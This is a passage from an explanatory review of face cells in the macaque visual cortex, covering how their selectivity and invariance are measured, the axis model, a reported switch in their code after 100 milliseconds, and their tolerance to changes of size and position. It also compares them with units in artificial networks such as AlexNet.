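# Invariance and Selectivity of Face Cells in Primate Visual Cortex, and Whether Artificial Networks Share Them

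## Face cells, the visual pathway and the terms used

Face cells are neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans that respond much more strongly to faces than to other images. Many keep responding when the face changes in size, position or viewpoint, within limits that differ from cell to cell. Most of what neuroscientists know about them comes from electrode recordings in macaque monkeys. Artificial neural networks that learn from photographs contain units with similar properties, and researchers still disagree about how closely these units resemble face cells.

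Face cells attract attention because any visual system has to recognize the same face across different images and still tell it apart from other faces. The image a face casts on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, changes as the face comes closer, turns away, moves into shade or is partly hidden. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, point out that we effectively never receive the same retinal image twice. But two different faces seen from the same angle in the same light cast very similar images, with the eyes, nose and mouth in the same arrangement and shadows in the same places.

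According to Moses, in *Face Recognition*, changing the lighting or viewing direction almost always alters the image of a face more than changing the person does. A system that only compared images would therefore often match the wrong ones. Representations that emphasised the horizontal features of the face worked best under changes in lighting, but a system that only compared these representations would still fail on up to 30% of the faces in the database.

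Object recognition is hard mainly because the same object can produce many different patterns on the retina. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) imagine a world where each object always produces the same pattern. An engineer there could build a machine that identifies almost any number of objects directly from that pattern.

People are good at recognizing the same person in different photographs when they know the face, and much worse when the face is a stranger's. Science News' *Same face, different person* describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues gave 20 British students a shuffled deck of 40 photographs, 20 of each of two Dutch celebrities the students had never seen. In this kind of task, people who do not know the faces typically sort the deck into seven to nine piles, one for each person they think they see, while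 people who know the faces make two.

### From the eye to inferotemporal cortex

Object recognition depends on a chain of cortical areas called the ventral pathway. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain. They then go to V2, V4 and finally inferotemporal cortex (IT), in the lower part of the temporal lobe. DiCarlo and colleagues report that each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so much of IT is active roughly 100 milliseconds after an image appears. Connections also run backwards along the pathway and sideways within each area, but the first responses come so quickly that signals have little time to travel around long loops.

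A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the cell's firing. Researchers measure it in degrees of visual angle (on a screen 57 cm from the eye, one centimetre spans about one degree). V1 cells near the centre of gaze can have fields smaller than a degree across. In IT, average field sizes range from 10 to about 25 degrees in three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite, and individual cells vary widely. A large receptive field does not by itself make a cell tolerant to changes in position, because the cell could respond over half the visual field and still respond to different things in different parts of it.

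### The discovery of face cells and face patches

Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender described 263 neurons in IT and the cortex just behind it in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (1972). They used fine electrodes to record from the brains of 17 anaesthetised monkeys while moving shapes across a screen. The median receptive field in IT proper covered 409 square degrees, equivalent to a square about 20 degrees on a side, and every field included or touched the fovea, the centre of gaze. With one exception, a cell's best stimulus was the same throughout its receptive field.

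One cell responded to no light stimulus until the experimenters gave up on it and waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing it with paper cutouts. No simple physical measure explained which shapes drove the cell, but resemblance to a monkey's hand, as judged by the experimenters, did. Faces get far less space in the paper. At least three cells responded better to complex coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces and trees, than to the standard bars of light, but the experimenters never determined which features mattered.

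Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald (2024), in *Cortical face processing systems*, credit Gross with discovering face cells and recall that the discovery seemed unbelievable. Gross's 1972 paper alone is weak evidence for cells that specialise in faces. Better evidence came about ten years later. In a 1981 recording that Yovel and colleagues reproduce, a neuron in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe, fires to monkey and human faces, including simplified ones, but not to a scrambled face.

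Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) made the first systematic count of face cells in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*. They tested 151 neurons across a wide stretch of IT with bars, edges and objects including a plastic head, a hand, a banana, a coiled snake and a large spider. Only three cells responded best to faces and two to hands. They then tested 50 neurons in a small zone of the superior temporal sulcus. On the first tests, 17 of these responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to anything else.

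Excitement does not explain the face cells' responses. The snake and the spider upset monkeys in their home cages but did not make the face cells respond, and neither did loud sounds or touch. Anaesthesia does not explain the responses either, because a separate group found face cells in awake monkeys at about the same time.

The yields of 3 face cells in 151 and 17 in 50 differ enough to suggest that face cells cluster, but for two decades nobody knew how tightly. As a graduate student, Doris Tsao scanned a monkey with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, while it looked at pictures of faces and other objects. Several regions of the temporal lobe responded selectively to faces. *How the Brain Reads Faces*, Tsao's account in Scientific American, contrasts this finding with the earlier view that face cells were scattered at random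 through IT. Imaging had already identified comparable regions in people, including the fusiform face area (FFA).

These regions in monkeys are the face patches. Each is only a few millimetres across, which helps explain why electrodes lowered without a map so often missed them. The zone Desimone and colleagues found lies about where imaging later placed the middle patches. Much of the single-cell work comes from four patches: the middle lateral (ML) and middle fundus (MF) patches, the anterior lateral patch (AL) farther forward, and the anterior medial patch (AM). When experimenters used scans to guide electrodes into ML and MF, faces significantly changed the firing of 97% of the visually responsive cells. Yovel and colleagues put the usual figure for face patches at 90% or more, depending on the criterion. They also describe the patches as a connected network, because electrical stimulation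 of one patch activates the others.

Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, describe a silicon probe 45 mm long with 4,416 recording sites, of which an experimenter can use 384 at a time. By switching between groups of sites, they recorded 3,029 neurons across several visual areas in one session, more than ten times the total from the 17 monkeys in the 1972 study.

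### Selectivity, tolerance and invariance

Selectivity is how strongly a cell distinguishes some stimuli from others, so it always depends on which stimuli are compared. A cell may distinguish faces sharply from fruit but hardly distinguish one face from another. Tsao and Livingstone (2008), in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, note that these two tasks have opposite requirements, since detecting a face requires the features that all faces share, while identifying someone requires the small differences between faces.

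Tolerance is the degree to which a cell's response, or its preference among stimuli, stays the same under a change that leaves the object the same. Invariance is complete tolerance, an ideal that real cells approach only over a limited range. Recognition also requires selectivity, because a cell that fired equally to every image would be invariant but could not help tell objects apart.

The definition of tolerance covers both absolute and relative tolerance. A cell has absolute tolerance if its response stays as strong after the change. It has relative tolerance if its responses to different stimuli keep the same order, however much they shrink. The firing rates below, in spikes per second, are for an invented cell that has relative but not absolute tolerance.

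| Stimulus | At the centre of gaze | 5° to the side | 10° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Face B | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Hand | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The response to face A falls by four-fifths as the face moves 10 degrees, so absolute tolerance is poor. But in every column, face A evokes a larger response than face B, and face B a larger one than the hand. One face cell recorded by Desimone and colleagues behaved much like this. It fired most to a face at the fovea and progressively less to the same face at 5, 10 and 15 degrees, but even at the outer positions it responded only to faces.

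The invented cell has a further property. Each column is a fixed multiple of the first, so its response to stimulus *s* at position *p* is a product:

r(s, p) = f(s) × g(p)

Here f depends only on the identity of the stimulus and g only on its position. DiCarlo and colleagues call such tuning separable and treat it as the mathematical form of tolerance. Separability is stricter than relative tolerance. If the last column were 12, 11 and 2, the order of preference would be the same, but the tuning would no longer be separable.

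The table also shows why one such cell cannot identify a stimulus on its own. A response of twelve spikes per second could come from face A far out to the side or from a stimulus at the centre that drives the cell only slightly more than a hand does. A later stage has to combine the responses of many cells with different preferences and receptive fields to tell these apart.

DiCarlo and Cox argue against full invariance in each cell, because a population of perfectly invariant cells would encode the identity of a face but lose its position, size and pose. On their view, the limited receptive fields of IT cells are an advantage, and a single cell only needs to keep its preferences over some range.

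### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from units, which are very simplified neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With that function, the unit's output is y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Units sit in layers. The first layer's inputs are the brightness values of the image's pixels, and in the plainest design each later layer takes the outputs of the one before. The weights usually start as random numbers. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures the error in its final output, such as a wrong name for a photograph, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. In a convolutional network, the kind researchers have most often compared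 with the ventral pathway, each unit in a layer responds to a small patch of the layer's input, and units at different positions share the same weights.

### Functional role

Even when a cell is selective and tolerant, it may be unclear how these properties help the animal. A property's functional role is what it enables the system to do, and researchers have two ways of testing that role.

The test of readout checks what a later stage could extract from the cells' responses. The usual model of a later stage is a neuron that takes a weighted sum of many cells' responses and fires if the sum passes a threshold. The test is informative because it allows only weighted sums, as an example from DiCarlo and Cox shows. They took computer models of two faces, Joe and Sam, and generated images of 120 by 120 pixels with mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting. Each image is a point in a space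 of 14,400 dimensions, one for each pixel. The images of Joe lie on one curved surface and those of Sam on another. The surfaces do not cross, so the pixels contain the information about which face is shown.

But the surfaces wrap around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper, and a weighted sum with a threshold can only divide the space with a flat boundary, so it cannot separate Joe from Sam. A sufficiently complicated decoder could still identify Joe from the pixels, so a test that allowed any decoder would not distinguish the retina from IT. DiCarlo and Cox report that a decoder limited to weighted sums could read an object's category from about 200 IT neurons despite changes in the object's position and size, but failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size.

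A successful readout does not show that the brain uses the information. To test that, experimenters have to disturb the cells and see which abilities are impaired. Gross and colleagues, in making the case for recording in IT, noted that removing it on both sides severely impairs a monkey's ability to learn visual discriminations but leaves its acuity intact and produces no blind areas. Some later lesion studies found mild deficits and others found none. DiCarlo and colleagues attributed this to the tasks, since only some required the animal to recognise objects across changes of view, and an animal may have another way to solve the rest. A missing deficit is therefore weak evidence against a functional role unless the task required the property in question.

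Both tests also work on artificial networks. A researcher can fit a weighted sum to the outputs of any layer, or switch off chosen units (called ablation) and measure which tasks the network then performs worse.

Whether a unit responds like a face cell is a separate question from whether the network depends on that unit. A unit could match every number in the invented table while nothing later in the network depended on it, and ablating it would then leave the network's output unchanged. How a cell or unit acquired its property is a third question. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image because its designers built it that way, whereas a cell in a monkey's cortex has to acquire its tolerance through growth, visual experience or both.

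## What face cells are selective for

Laboratories use different scores and cut-offs to decide whether a cell is face-selective. Rolls and Tovee (1995) describe a rule from earlier work that counts a cell as face-selective if its response to the best face is more than twice its response to the best non-face stimulus, in a set that includes gratings, geometric shapes and solid objects. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* also uses a factor of two, but compares faces with bodies and fruit. A cell that responds strongly to clocks would fail the first rule if the set contained a clock, but it could still pass a test against bodies and fruit.

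Many laboratories turn the ratio into a face selectivity index, where R is the average response:

index = (R_face − R_object) / (R_face + R_object)

The index is 0 for a cell with no preference and 1 for a cell that responds only to faces. A cell that responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects has an index of 1/3, so a cut-off of 0.33 is equivalent to requiring a twofold difference. The invented cell in the earlier table has an index of 0.67 at all three positions, because its responses to the faces and the hand shrink by the same factor. Among the cells that passed the twofold test in *Color Tuning*, the median index was 0.60 in ML and 0.92 in AL, which correspond to a fourfold and a 24-fold difference.

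The index ignores how much a cell's responses vary from one image to the next. Another score, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), takes this into account by dividing the difference between the average responses by their typical spread. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, define it this way:

d′ = (mean_face − mean_object) / √(½(σ²_face + σ²_object))

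Here σ² is the variance of the cell's responses across the images of each kind. Three invented cells show how the two scores can disagree. For simplicity, each cell's responses have the same standard deviation for faces as for objects.

| Cell | Mean response to faces | Mean response to objects | Standard deviation | Index | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
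| 3 | 54 | 46 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Cells 1 and 2 have the same index, but the responses of cell 2 to faces and objects overlap more. Cell 3 fires only slightly more to faces than to objects, and an index cut-off of 0.33 would exclude it. Yet it separates faces from objects as well as cell 2 does, because its responses vary little.

Shi and colleagues counted a cell as face-selective if its d′ reached 0.2 in its best 20-millisecond window between 80 and 140 milliseconds after the image appeared. This criterion is lenient. If the responses to faces and objects follow bell curves of equal width, a cell with a d′ of 0.2 responds more strongly to a randomly chosen face than to a randomly chosen object about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a cell with no preference.

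Shi and colleagues found that only 54.5% of the 310 visually responsive cells they recorded in ML were face-selective, compared with the 97% reported for ML and MF in 2010. They attribute the difference to their electrodes. The earlier recordings used single tungsten electrodes, whereas silicon probes also pick up small cells, poorly isolated cells and cells that barely respond to images. Parts of the probe also often lay outside the patch.

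The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 54.5% amounts to about 169 cells, which would be only 30% of all 563 units the probe recorded in ML in that monkey, responsive or not. The statistical threshold can change the percentage too. In the human recordings described in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses in human association cortex*, the share of face-selective cells in one participant fell from 98.1% to 86.5% when the researchers tightened the threshold from p < 0.05 to p < 0.01. A percentage of face cells therefore means little without the selectivity criterion and sampling method behind it.

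### Eyes, contrast, geometry and context

A high score shows that a cell responds more to faces than to the other images in the test, but not which features of faces cause the response. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from ML in two monkeys and, in one of them, also from the posterior lateral patch (PL), which lies farther back. In both patches, activity related to the eyes appeared before activity related to the rest of the face. Blacking out the eyes delayed the response to the face but did not eliminate it.

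Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012) reported that many face cells are also selective for contrast, meaning that their responses depend on which parts of the face are darker than others. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) used cartoon faces to vary geometric features such as the distance between the eyes. They found that different cells in the middle patches detected different combinations of face parts. When a cell was sensitive to a geometric feature, its response most often rose steadily from one extreme of the feature's range to the other.

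Researchers disagree about how far face cells respond to the face as a whole. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) found that local features mattered more in the anterior patches than combinations of features did. The features that matter may not need to look like parts of a face. Face cells also respond to some extent to clocks, fruit and single eyes. This led Bardon, Xiao, Ponce and colleagues (2022) to use an algorithm to evolve images that drove face cells strongly, with a generative network that was not limited to realistic objects. The resulting images did not look much like faces to human viewers.

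Face cells can respond when no face is visible. Arcaro and colleagues showed monkeys natural scenes 16 degrees across while the animals looked at a fixed spot. They shifted the scene from trial to trial so that a different part fell on the cells' receptive fields each time, and mapped how strongly the cells responded to each part. In photographs where an object hid the face, cells in ML responded more to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the picture. They also responded when masks, baskets or paper bags covered people's heads.

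Responses to hidden faces came 30 to 40 milliseconds later than responses to visible faces. They became significantly different from responses to the rest of the picture at 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 milliseconds for visible faces. The cells did not respond to features elsewhere in the pictures that resembled a visible sliver of head or neck, which suggests that such slivers did not cause the responses to hidden faces.

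To test whether the body was responsible, Arcaro and colleagues put two copies of the same object into a scene, one above a body and one elsewhere. ML cells responded more to the copy above the body. The body did not change their response to a real face, so context seems to matter only when it is unclear whether a face is there. The same cells had responded weakly to bodies shown alone in the receptive field, so a standard test with isolated pictures would have missed the effect.

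### The preferred axis

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, proposed a model that predicts how strongly a cell will respond to a new face, which a list of effective features does not. They marked 58 landmarks, such as points around the eyes and along the chin, on each of 200 photographs of faces seen from the front. The positions of the landmarks describe the shape of the face. They then warped every photograph so that its landmarks matched the average positions, and used the term "appearance" for the differences that remained, such as complexion.

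Chang and Tsao next used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. They kept 25 directions for shape and 25 for appearance, so each face is described by 50 numbers, which are its coordinates in a 50-dimensional face space with the average face at the origin. They generated 2,000 new faces from this space and showed them to two monkeys while recording from 205 face cells, 106 in ML and MF and 99 in AM.

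The model says that a cell's response is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers:

r = c·f = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀

The list f describes the face, and the list c contains the cell's weights. The weights define a direction in face space, called the cell's preferred axis, along which its response rises. Fuller versions of the model add a constant, because the cell also responds to the average face, and let the response depart from a straight line at extreme values.

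In a face space with only two dimensions, a cell with preferred axis c = (2, −1) would respond to the face (3, 1) with 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. It would respond equally to the face (2, −1), since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, even though the two faces differ in both features. The step from the second face to the first is (1, 2), which is at right angles to the preferred axis because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Any further step in that direction also leaves the response at 5. A step of the same length along the axis, from (3, 1) to (5, 0), doubles the response to 10.

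In this model, a cell that is selective along one direction is invariant along every direction at right angles to it, so with 50 dimensions it is invariant along 49 axes. This invariance does not by itself help to recognise anyone, because the cell may respond equally to faces of different people. A second cell with c = (1, 1) would separate the two faces in the example, responding with 4 to (3, 1) and 1 to (2, −1).

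The main rival to the axis model was the exemplar model, in which each cell responds most to one particular face and less to other faces the farther they lie from it in face space. Under both models, the response can rise steadily in one direction. At right angles to that direction, an exemplar cell should respond most near the middle and less on either side, while an axis cell should respond equally everywhere. Chang and Tsao found that responses were nearly flat, as the axis model predicts.

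In a stricter test, they worked out a cell's preferred axis during the recording, synthesised faces that varied along it and at right angles to it, and showed these faces to the same cell. In 22 cells, the response varied on average only 8.5% as much at right angles to the axis as along it. They also compared how well the two models predicted the responses of 32 cells to 100 faces not used for fitting. The axis model explained 57% of the variance and the exemplar model 42%. Because a cell's response to the same face varies from one showing to the next, even a perfect model could have explained only about 71%.

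The axis model also accounts for some cells in AM that respond to only a few faces. The faces that drove such a cell sometimes bore no obvious resemblance to each other, although these cells had looked like detectors for particular people. According to the axis model, these faces all lie far out along the cell's preferred axis but far apart in directions perpendicular to it. Chang and Tsao use the term "metamers", from the study of colour, for different faces that evoke the same response in a cell.

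If responses are weighted sums of features, a later stage should be able to recover the features by taking weighted sums of responses. Chang and Tsao did this with the responses of all 205 cells and reconstructed faces that closely resembled the ones the monkeys had seen. The method picked the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. ML and MF carried more information about shape, and AM more about appearance.

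In a commentary on this work, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected to the claim that it had cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They argued that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode individual faces, and that the idea of one cell for each face was a straw man. They are right that population coding was an old idea, but the exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested does not require one cell for each face. Many cells broadly tuned around different preferred faces would also form a population code, and the flat responses are evidence against that kind of code too.

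A more serious limitation is that all 2,000 test images were faces. The results show how a cell's responses vary from one face to another, but not whether its responses to other objects, such as shoes and teapots, follow the same rule.

### A code for faces or for objects in general

On what is often called the domain-specific view, face cells use mechanisms that process only faces. People see differences between facial features much better when they belong to a whole, upright face. This suggested to some researchers that the brain first decides whether an image is a face and analyses the details only if it is. On the domain-general view, a face cell applies the same rule to every image, and faces happen to drive it most strongly.

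Bao, She, McGill and Tsao made the general view concrete in 2020 using AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network trained to sort photographs into object categories. The layer after its convolutional layers, called fc6, has 4,096 units, each of which receives input from the whole image. They applied principal component analysis to this layer's outputs to get an object space, in which similar objects lie close together. The first dimension of this space runs roughly from stubby to spiky shapes, and the second from animate to inanimate things.

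Bao and colleagues found four networks of regions in monkey IT, one for each quadrant of this two-dimensional space. The face patches belong to the network for stubby, animate things and the body patches to the one for spiky, animate things. On this account, a face cell is one whose preferred axis points towards the quadrant that contains faces. However, the two dimensions do not capture the whole layout of IT. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports the same four networks in two more monkeys. The two animate networks overlapped well with stripes of cortex that prefer animate things, but the four networks could not account for the gaps between those stripes.

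If a face cell applies one rule to all images, its responses to objects should predict how strongly it prefers faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, tested this by showing hundreds of objects and recording from cells in and around the face patches. The cells gave graded responses to non-face objects, and these responses predicted how face-selective each cell was. Features from networks trained to classify objects in general explained this link, and did so better than features from networks trained to classify faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain it.

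A follow-up, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, extended the argument to objects in which people see a face. A model fitted only to objects that do not look like faces could predict which of these illusory faces activated the cells. The cells responded mostly to particular parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, whether or not the parts were arranged like a face. This result fits a general code well, but it does not explain how the same cells tell real faces apart.

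### The code changes after 100 milliseconds

Shi and colleagues tested both views on the same cells and followed the code over time. Three macaques looked at a fixed spot while greyscale pictures appeared for 150 milliseconds each, with gaps of the same length. The main set contained 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects. The researchers described each picture with 60 numbers derived from AlexNet's fc6 layer. For each cell, they then calculated an object axis from its responses to objects alone and a face axis from its responses to faces alone. The two axes should point the same way if the general view is right.

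The central results come from the 151 ML cells in one monkey that passed the test for face selectivity and whose responses to new images both axes partly predicted. When Shi and colleagues averaged each response from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the two axes were almost unrelated. The object axes all pointed roughly towards the region where faces lie, while the same cells' face axes pointed in many different directions. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category.

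Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows and found that the average, which on its own would have seemed to clearly support the domain-specific view, had mixed two different codes. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the face axis and the object axis pointed in similar directions, as the general view predicts. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed in many cells together, in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of ML cells, it clearly reversed in the first two dimensions of object space, so the faces that had driven the cell most strongly along those dimensions now drove it least. The object axis did not change in this way when the monkey viewed an object.

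AM cells went through a similar sequence somewhat later, and 57% of them reversed. The other monkeys' results agreed with the first's.

Reversing the axis alone would not help to tell faces apart, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the cell with c = (2, −1) also has a constant of 10, so that both faces, (3, 1) and (2, −1), evoke a response of 15. If the axis reverses to (−2, 1), both faces evoke a response of 5, so the cell still doesn't distinguish them. If it changes to (−1, 2), the responses are 9 and 6. The new axis still points largely backwards, but it also has a component in a direction that previously did not affect the cell's response.

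Shi and colleagues found both kinds of change. In a second 60-dimensional space, built only from faces, the weights reversed in the first few dimensions, which carry the largest differences between faces. In the remaining dimensions, cells lost some of their earlier sensitivities and gained new ones. One cell, for example, became sensitive to a combination of eye spacing, chin shape and complexion. The population's responses also became more varied. It took 79 dimensions to explain 90% of their variance between 80 and 100 milliseconds, and 91 between 120 and 140 milliseconds.

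To test whether the later code carried more information about identity, the experimenters reconstructed faces from the responses in early, late and mixed time windows of equal total length. They estimated each face's features from a weighted sum of responses, and a generative network turned the features into a picture. They then used a face-recognition network to judge which window's picture was closest to the best one the generator could produce. With only a few cells, the early window did best, probably because in that window the cells shared a few dimensions that account for much of the difference between faces. With more cells, the late and mixed windows did better. Weights fitted to the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and the reverse also failed.

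Shi and colleagues made synthetic faces in which the large, easily visible differences between faces could take only a few fixed values. The responses still separated individuals better at later times, so the gain did not come only from those differences. These tests measured how well identity could be read out from the responses. The monkeys did not have to identify anyone, so the experiment could not show whether recognition depended on the switch.

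### Other explanations for the switch

Shi and colleagues tested several ways the change of axis could be an artefact of the method or a by-product of something simpler. The change still appeared when faces and objects were mixed at random, so the monkeys coming to expect faces after seeing many in a row is unlikely to explain it. It also appeared in a face space built from a different network, trained to recognise people, so it did not depend much on the choice of AlexNet.

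Faces occupy a small corner of object space, so an axis fitted to faces might also differ from one fitted to objects even if the cell used a single rule for both. To test this, the experimenters ran the same analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in AlexNet's fc6 layer. Each of these units has, almost by construction, a single axis in a space derived from its own layer. Their face and object axes were correlated, so the method does not by itself make the two axes differ. AlexNet could not have shown the switch, because signals pass through it once and each unit gives one output per image.

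Shi and colleagues tested whether strong firing alone makes face cells switch to the code for telling faces apart. They compared the 100 objects that drove the cells most strongly with the 100 faces that drove them least. The objects evoked responses 1.29 times as strong on average, but only the faces produced the switch. Animal bodies without visible heads also drove the cells more strongly than some faces did, but without producing the switch. This bears on the results of Arcaro and colleagues because it shows that a body can make face cells fire without making them switch codes.

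Fatigue did not seem to explain the reversal either. A simulated cell with a single axis kept nearly the same axis when its firing threshold rose after a strong response. Weak responses might also arrive late and outlast the strong ones, making the ranking look reversed. If that were the cause, the reversal should disappear among the faces that drive a cell best, but it did not.

This leaves interactions between cells as the likeliest cause. The change in ML came before the change in AM, so signals sent back from AM cannot have started it. Shi and colleagues suspect lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress others in the same area. They built a model of 100 units in which each unit's activity depends on its input and on what all the units did a moment earlier:

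h_t = tanh(x_t + W h_{t−1})

Here h_t is the list of activities at time t, x_t is the input, W contains the connection strengths between units, and tanh keeps each activity between −1 and 1. The model received the same input twice, and training adjusted W until the activity at the second step was the reverse of the input. In the trained model, a simple form of lateral inhibition was enough to reverse an axis. Because the model was trained to produce a reversal, this is evidence that such connections can produce one, but not that they do so in IT. In *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (The Transmitter, 2026), Tsao said that early findings favour local circuits over signals from higher areas, but that the team lacks "clinching evidence".

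### What becomes of a fixed selectivity

The timing of the responses largely settles the dispute about specificity. Vinken and colleagues compared the coding of faces and objects but did not track how it changed over time. The early responses that Shi and colleagues recorded fit a general code, but the later responses to faces do not. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the two theories described the same thing at different times.

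"Face-specific" may be too strong a term for the later code. Shi and colleagues also recorded outside the face patches, where many cells changed their axes when the monkey saw the cell's preferred kind of object, though usually less strongly and consistently than in face patches. If other laboratories confirm this, much of IT may switch from a general to a specialised code, with faces as the clearest case. Within the face patches, human and monkey faces produced robust switches, dog faces had variable effects, and objects with illusory faces had weaker effects.

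The purpose of the switch is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart, and the reconstructions support this interpretation. Johannes Fahrenfort, a cognitive psychologist quoted by The Transmitter, suggested that it could equally reflect a change in how the brain organises the image or in what the animal consciously sees. Shi replied that these interpretations could describe the same event at different levels. The team hopes to train monkeys to report when they see a face, so that it can compare the switch with what the animals perceive.

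The switch means that a face cell's preference among faces changes during its response. The axis model can still describe the cell within a short window, but over longer periods its weights must vary with time. The response is then r(t) = c(t)·f plus a constant, where c(t) follows a different course for faces than for objects. Chang and Tsao used responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds in their reconstructions, which includes both codes. Their axes probably reflect mostly the later code, because the face axis had settled by about 118 milliseconds in the recordings of Shi and colleagues.

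A cell's axis can also depend on whether the monkey already knows the face. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports that the axis changes late in the response to familiar faces. Two faces that evoke the same response in a cell at one moment may therefore evoke different responses a few hundredths of a second later, or once one of them has become familiar.

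## Tolerance to changes of size and position

When a face moves twice as far away, its retinal image shrinks to half its width and every edge shifts. A cell that responded only to particular edges in particular places would stop firing. Rolls and Baylis (1986), in *Size and contrast have only small effects on the responses to faces*, measured how large a change in size face cells tolerate.

The experimenters recorded from 900 neurons in and around the superior temporal sulcus of two awake macaques. Of these, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to the most effective face as to any non-face stimulus, and the experimenters tested 42 of them with faces of different sizes. The face either filled a screen 12 degrees wide or appeared at a half, a quarter or an eighth of that size. Another picture showed the central part of the face enlarged. The experimenters extended the range of sizes by moving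 the screen nearer or farther away.

For each cell, Rolls and Baylis worked out the range of sizes over which the response stayed above half its maximum. The median range was 12-fold, and 95% of the cells had a range of more than fourfold. Vision scientists usually give such ranges in octaves, or doublings, and a 12-fold range is about 3.6 octaves. A cell with this range could give at least half its maximum response to both a face 2 degrees wide and one 24 degrees wide. By the same criterion, V1 cells tested with striped patterns often cover only 1.5 octaves, or 2.8-fold.

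Face size had almost no effect on six cells. Another 13 tolerated a wide range of sizes but fired less when the face was very small or very large. Eleven fired more as the face got larger, and three fired most to the smallest face.

The size of a face's retinal image depends on both its actual size and its distance. To separate the two, the experimenters varied picture size and screen distance independently for 22 cells. In 18 of them, any effect of size or distance depended on the angle the face covered at the retina. These cells would respond equally to a picture 20 cm across at one metre and one 40 cm across at two metres, because both cover about the same angle. The firing of the other four cells followed the actual size of the picture over a fourfold range of distances. Rolls and Baylis suggest that such cells could help the brain rule out objects too large or too small to be faces.

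The same study tested photographic negatives, in which light and dark are swapped. As a population, the cells responded almost as strongly to negatives as to normal pictures. This fits poorly with the later finding by Ohayon and colleagues that many face cells depend on which parts of a face are darker than others. The two groups used different methods to choose cells and to vary contrast, so neither result settles how much a typical face cell depends on contrast.

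### Why another study found less size tolerance

Ito and colleagues (1995), in *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, found much less tolerance to size changes in anterior IT as a whole than Rolls and Baylis found in face cells. Only 21% of Ito's cells responded over more than four octaves of size, and 43% responded over less than two. About 5% of Rolls and Baylis's face cells had a range as narrow as two octaves.

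The choice of cells and stimuli could explain much of the gap. Rolls and Baylis selected cells that preferred faces and showed them whole faces. Ito and colleagues studied anterior IT cells more generally, in anaesthetised monkeys. They first identified the features critical for activating each cell, then varied stimulus size. A whole face contains features at several scales, so a cell might keep firing as the face grows because a different part of the face becomes effective. This is less likely with a stimulus reduced to one critical feature.

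The size range also depends on how weak a response can be and still count. A hypothetical cell might fire at 40 spikes per second to a face 8 degrees wide, at 30 to faces of 4 and 16 degrees, and at 20 to faces of 2 and 32 degrees. Its range is four octaves if the cut-off is half the maximum response, but only two if the cut-off is three-quarters. Figures from two laboratories are therefore comparable only if both used the same cut-off.

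A cell that responds to a narrow range of sizes can still keep its preferences within that range. Ito and colleagues found that cells mostly kept their selectivity for shape at every size they responded to, although half of the cells showed subtle but significant changes. The best size varied from 1.7 to 30 degrees between cells, so a population of such cells also carries information about image size. Ito and colleagues link the size-specific cells to psychological evidence that long-term memory stores images of objects at particular sizes.

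### A shift of one and a half degrees

In *Anterior Inferotemporal Neurons of Monkeys Engaged in Object Recognition*, DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) found that shifting a stimulus by a degree or two can silence an IT cell. Early maps of IT had suggested that such a shift would have little effect, because they gave receptive fields about 20 degrees across.

Two monkeys learned to recognise four outline shapes, each about 0.6 degrees wide. On each trial, the monkey looked at a small point and one shape appeared either at the centre of gaze or 1.5 degrees to the left or right. The monkey could not predict the shape or its position, and reported which shape it saw by looking towards one of four corners of the screen. At the centre, the two monkeys were right 94% and 88% of the time, and accuracy fell only slightly at the sides.

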